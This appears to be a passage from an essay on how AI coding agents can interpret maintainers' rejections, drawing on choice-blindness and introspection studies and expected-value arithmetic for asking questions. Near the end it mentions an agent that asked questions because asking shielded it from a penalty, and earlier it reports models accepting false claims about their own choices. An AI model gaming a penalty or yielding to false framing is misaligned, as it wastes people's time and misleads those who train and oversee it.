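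The original choice-blindness experiment, published in 2005, used pairs of faces, and participants spotted only 13% of the swaps as they happened. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated it with 32 people in Singapore and found a similar rate, 16.9%. More people mentioned the swaps when the researchers asked afterwards whether there had been any problems, which brought the share of participants who had reported at least one swap to 75%.

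### Did people really fail to notice?

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025) suspected that many people notice a swap but say nothing. In their main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs, then looked for five seconds at the photograph presented as their choice before explaining the choice aloud. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time and correctly identified 84% afterwards. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned.

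Ten participants never reported a swap during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. They knew what they had chosen but went along with what the experimenter seemed to want.

We can't tell how many of Wu's participants also noticed the swap but said nothing. Nine described it in a final questionnaire, though they hadn't objected to any of their own swaps. But the photographs were easier to tell apart than two short texts about the same question, so more of Wu's participants may have missed the swap. Wu points out that the developer ends up with the same false record either way. The remedy depends on which happened, because someone who notices a mistake but stays silent may speak up if the page has a button for "This isn't what I chose".

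People can also keep their original preferences after a swap they fail to report. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic faces looked, then changed three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed about 41% of the changes. But when they learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3% of cases.

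### How well people know their own reasons

A better way to test ordinary reasons is to compare what people say with what they chose, without manipulating the choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes such as size or traffic noise. The participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the same weights from the choices and calculated the correlation between the two sets, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

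The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Experts on decision-making had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accurate guesses, were still worse at naming the weights than that person was. This suggests people knew something about their reasons that their behaviour didn't reveal to others.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had ignored all but the most important one. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which of six methods they had used. Accuracy also varied widely between people, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured predicted it. An agent therefore can't assume that a thoughtful or confident maintainer explains herself more accurately than others.

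The results of these experiments are largely compatible. People often know which features mattered to their choice if they could see those features and were paying attention, as Morris and colleagues had told them to. They can also give a convincing reason for a choice they never made when asked as if they had made it. Wu's experiment therefore shows that a fluent, specific reason can be false, but it doesn't measure how often people invent reasons for choices they did make. Nobody had swapped the maintainer's decision, so her explanation is probably more reliable than those in the swapped trials.

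A maintainer's situation is closer to Wu's if an agent asks about an old decision using a faulty record, or starts with "Since you dislike new dependencies…". The agent should show her the pull request and her actual decision, and ask for the reason without suggesting one. A maintainer may also know exactly why she closed a volunteer's pull request but give a kinder reason, a problem that none of these experiments tested.

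Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu falsely told 15 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier explanation was still visible. But one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%, when its first answer contained only its choice, without an explanation. When Wu stated the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

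### When a question is worth asking

An answer is valuable only if it could change what the agent does. In the invented date library example, the chance of a model error is 40% after the silent closure and 13% once the tests pass. Suppose that penalising the output gains 10 if the code was at fault, because the agent learns to avoid the bug, and loses 8 if it wasn't, because the agent unlearns something good, while doing nothing gains 0.

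If there is a 40% chance that the rejection reflects a real error, penalising without asking has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8, so an agent that doesn't ask should do nothing. A perfectly reliable answer would let the agent penalise only real errors, for an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Suppose instead that the maintainer's answer is right 80% of the time, whether or not there was an error. The agent penalises the output if she reports an error. She correctly reports an error with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and wrongly reports one with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The answer is worth 0.32 × 10 − 0.12 × 8 = 2.24.

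If the chance of an error starts at 13%, the same answer is worth nothing. Her saying there was an error raises that chance only to about 37%, and penalising makes sense only above 8 ÷ 18, or about 44%. The agent would therefore do nothing whatever she said.

| Chance of an error | Perfect answer | Answer that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 2.24 |
| 13% | 1.3 | 0 |

At 13%, her answers would have to be right more than about 84% of the time to be worth anything. The kind of mistake she makes also matters. Suppose she is too polite to mention half of the real errors but never blames sound code. At 40%, she is again right 80% of the time, and her answer is worth 2. At 13%, her answer is still worth 0.65, because the agent can trust her when she reports an error.

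Running the tests first would have been better than asking her. In the same example, they fail for 80% of faulty code and 10% of sound code, so running them at the start is worth 0.32 × 10 − 0.06 × 8 = 2.72. That is more than her answer is worth, and it takes none of her time. If the tests fail, the chance of an error rises to 84%, and it would stay above 44% even if she then said the code was fine. Whether they pass or fail, asking her about errors afterwards is no longer useful.

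A question about a different cause may still be worth asking. After the tests pass, there is a 33% chance that a constraint such as the freeze caused the rejection. Suppose that proposing the swap again later gains 6 if this is true and loses 3 if it isn't. An answer about the timing is then worth about 1.2 if such answers are right 80% of the time, even though an answer about errors is worth nothing.

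The agent also has to subtract the value of the maintainer's time and allow for questions she ignores. If she answers one question in four, the expected value of asking falls from 2.24 to 0.56, and she still has to read all four. Asking is easier to justify before changing shared weights than before saving a note.

### Checking a stated reason

The most direct way to check a stated reason is to fix only the fault the maintainer named and ask again. If she blamed the extra packages, the agent can offer the same change without them. Suppose there is a 70% chance that her stated reason was the real one, and that she would accept the repaired version 80% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that her reason was real then rises to 95% if she accepts and falls to 34% if she refuses.

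This works best when the reason names something the agent can change separately. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which looks for the reasons behind a reward model's scores, has a language model propose reasons that each describe a single behaviour a small edit could add or remove. "It adds three packages" meets this standard, but "it feels risky" doesn't. The agent should change only that one thing and note what else has happened between the two proposals. If the freeze ended in that time, she might have accepted the original version too.

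The agent can also repeat the question later, without showing the maintainer her earlier answer, because she may simply agree with it. A reason that changes from week to week is a poor basis for a lasting update, but the agent shouldn't expect reasons to be more consistent than choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people often failed to repeat their choices in a three-day retest, so it evaluated its models only on strong preferences. Even a consistent answer could be a habitual excuse, or come from someone who never had a clear preference.

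The agent can also compare her stated reason with her past decisions, as Morris and colleagues did. If she says she avoids new dependencies but has merged eight of the last ten changes that added one, something else probably mattered more this time. This check takes none of her time, but it needs many decisions in which the features vary independently. Few maintainers will have made 100 such decisions, so the result will usually be weak evidence.

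Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they decide. A project could do this once, in its guide for contributors, and agents could then check each proposal against the guide. Criteria written in advance can't be excuses made up to justify closing a particular proposal, though maintainers don't always follow their own rules.

Each repeated question and revised proposal gives the maintainer more to read, and an agent may ask even when it doesn't need the answer, as Cursor's Composer did when asking protected it from a penalty. The developer should therefore consider the maintainer's time when deciding when an agent should ask. A maintainer with forty agent pull requests to close would spend 40 minutes answering a one-minute question about each. She would spend four minutes if the agents first ran the tests and read the project's notices, then asked only about the four closures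 where her answer could change the update.
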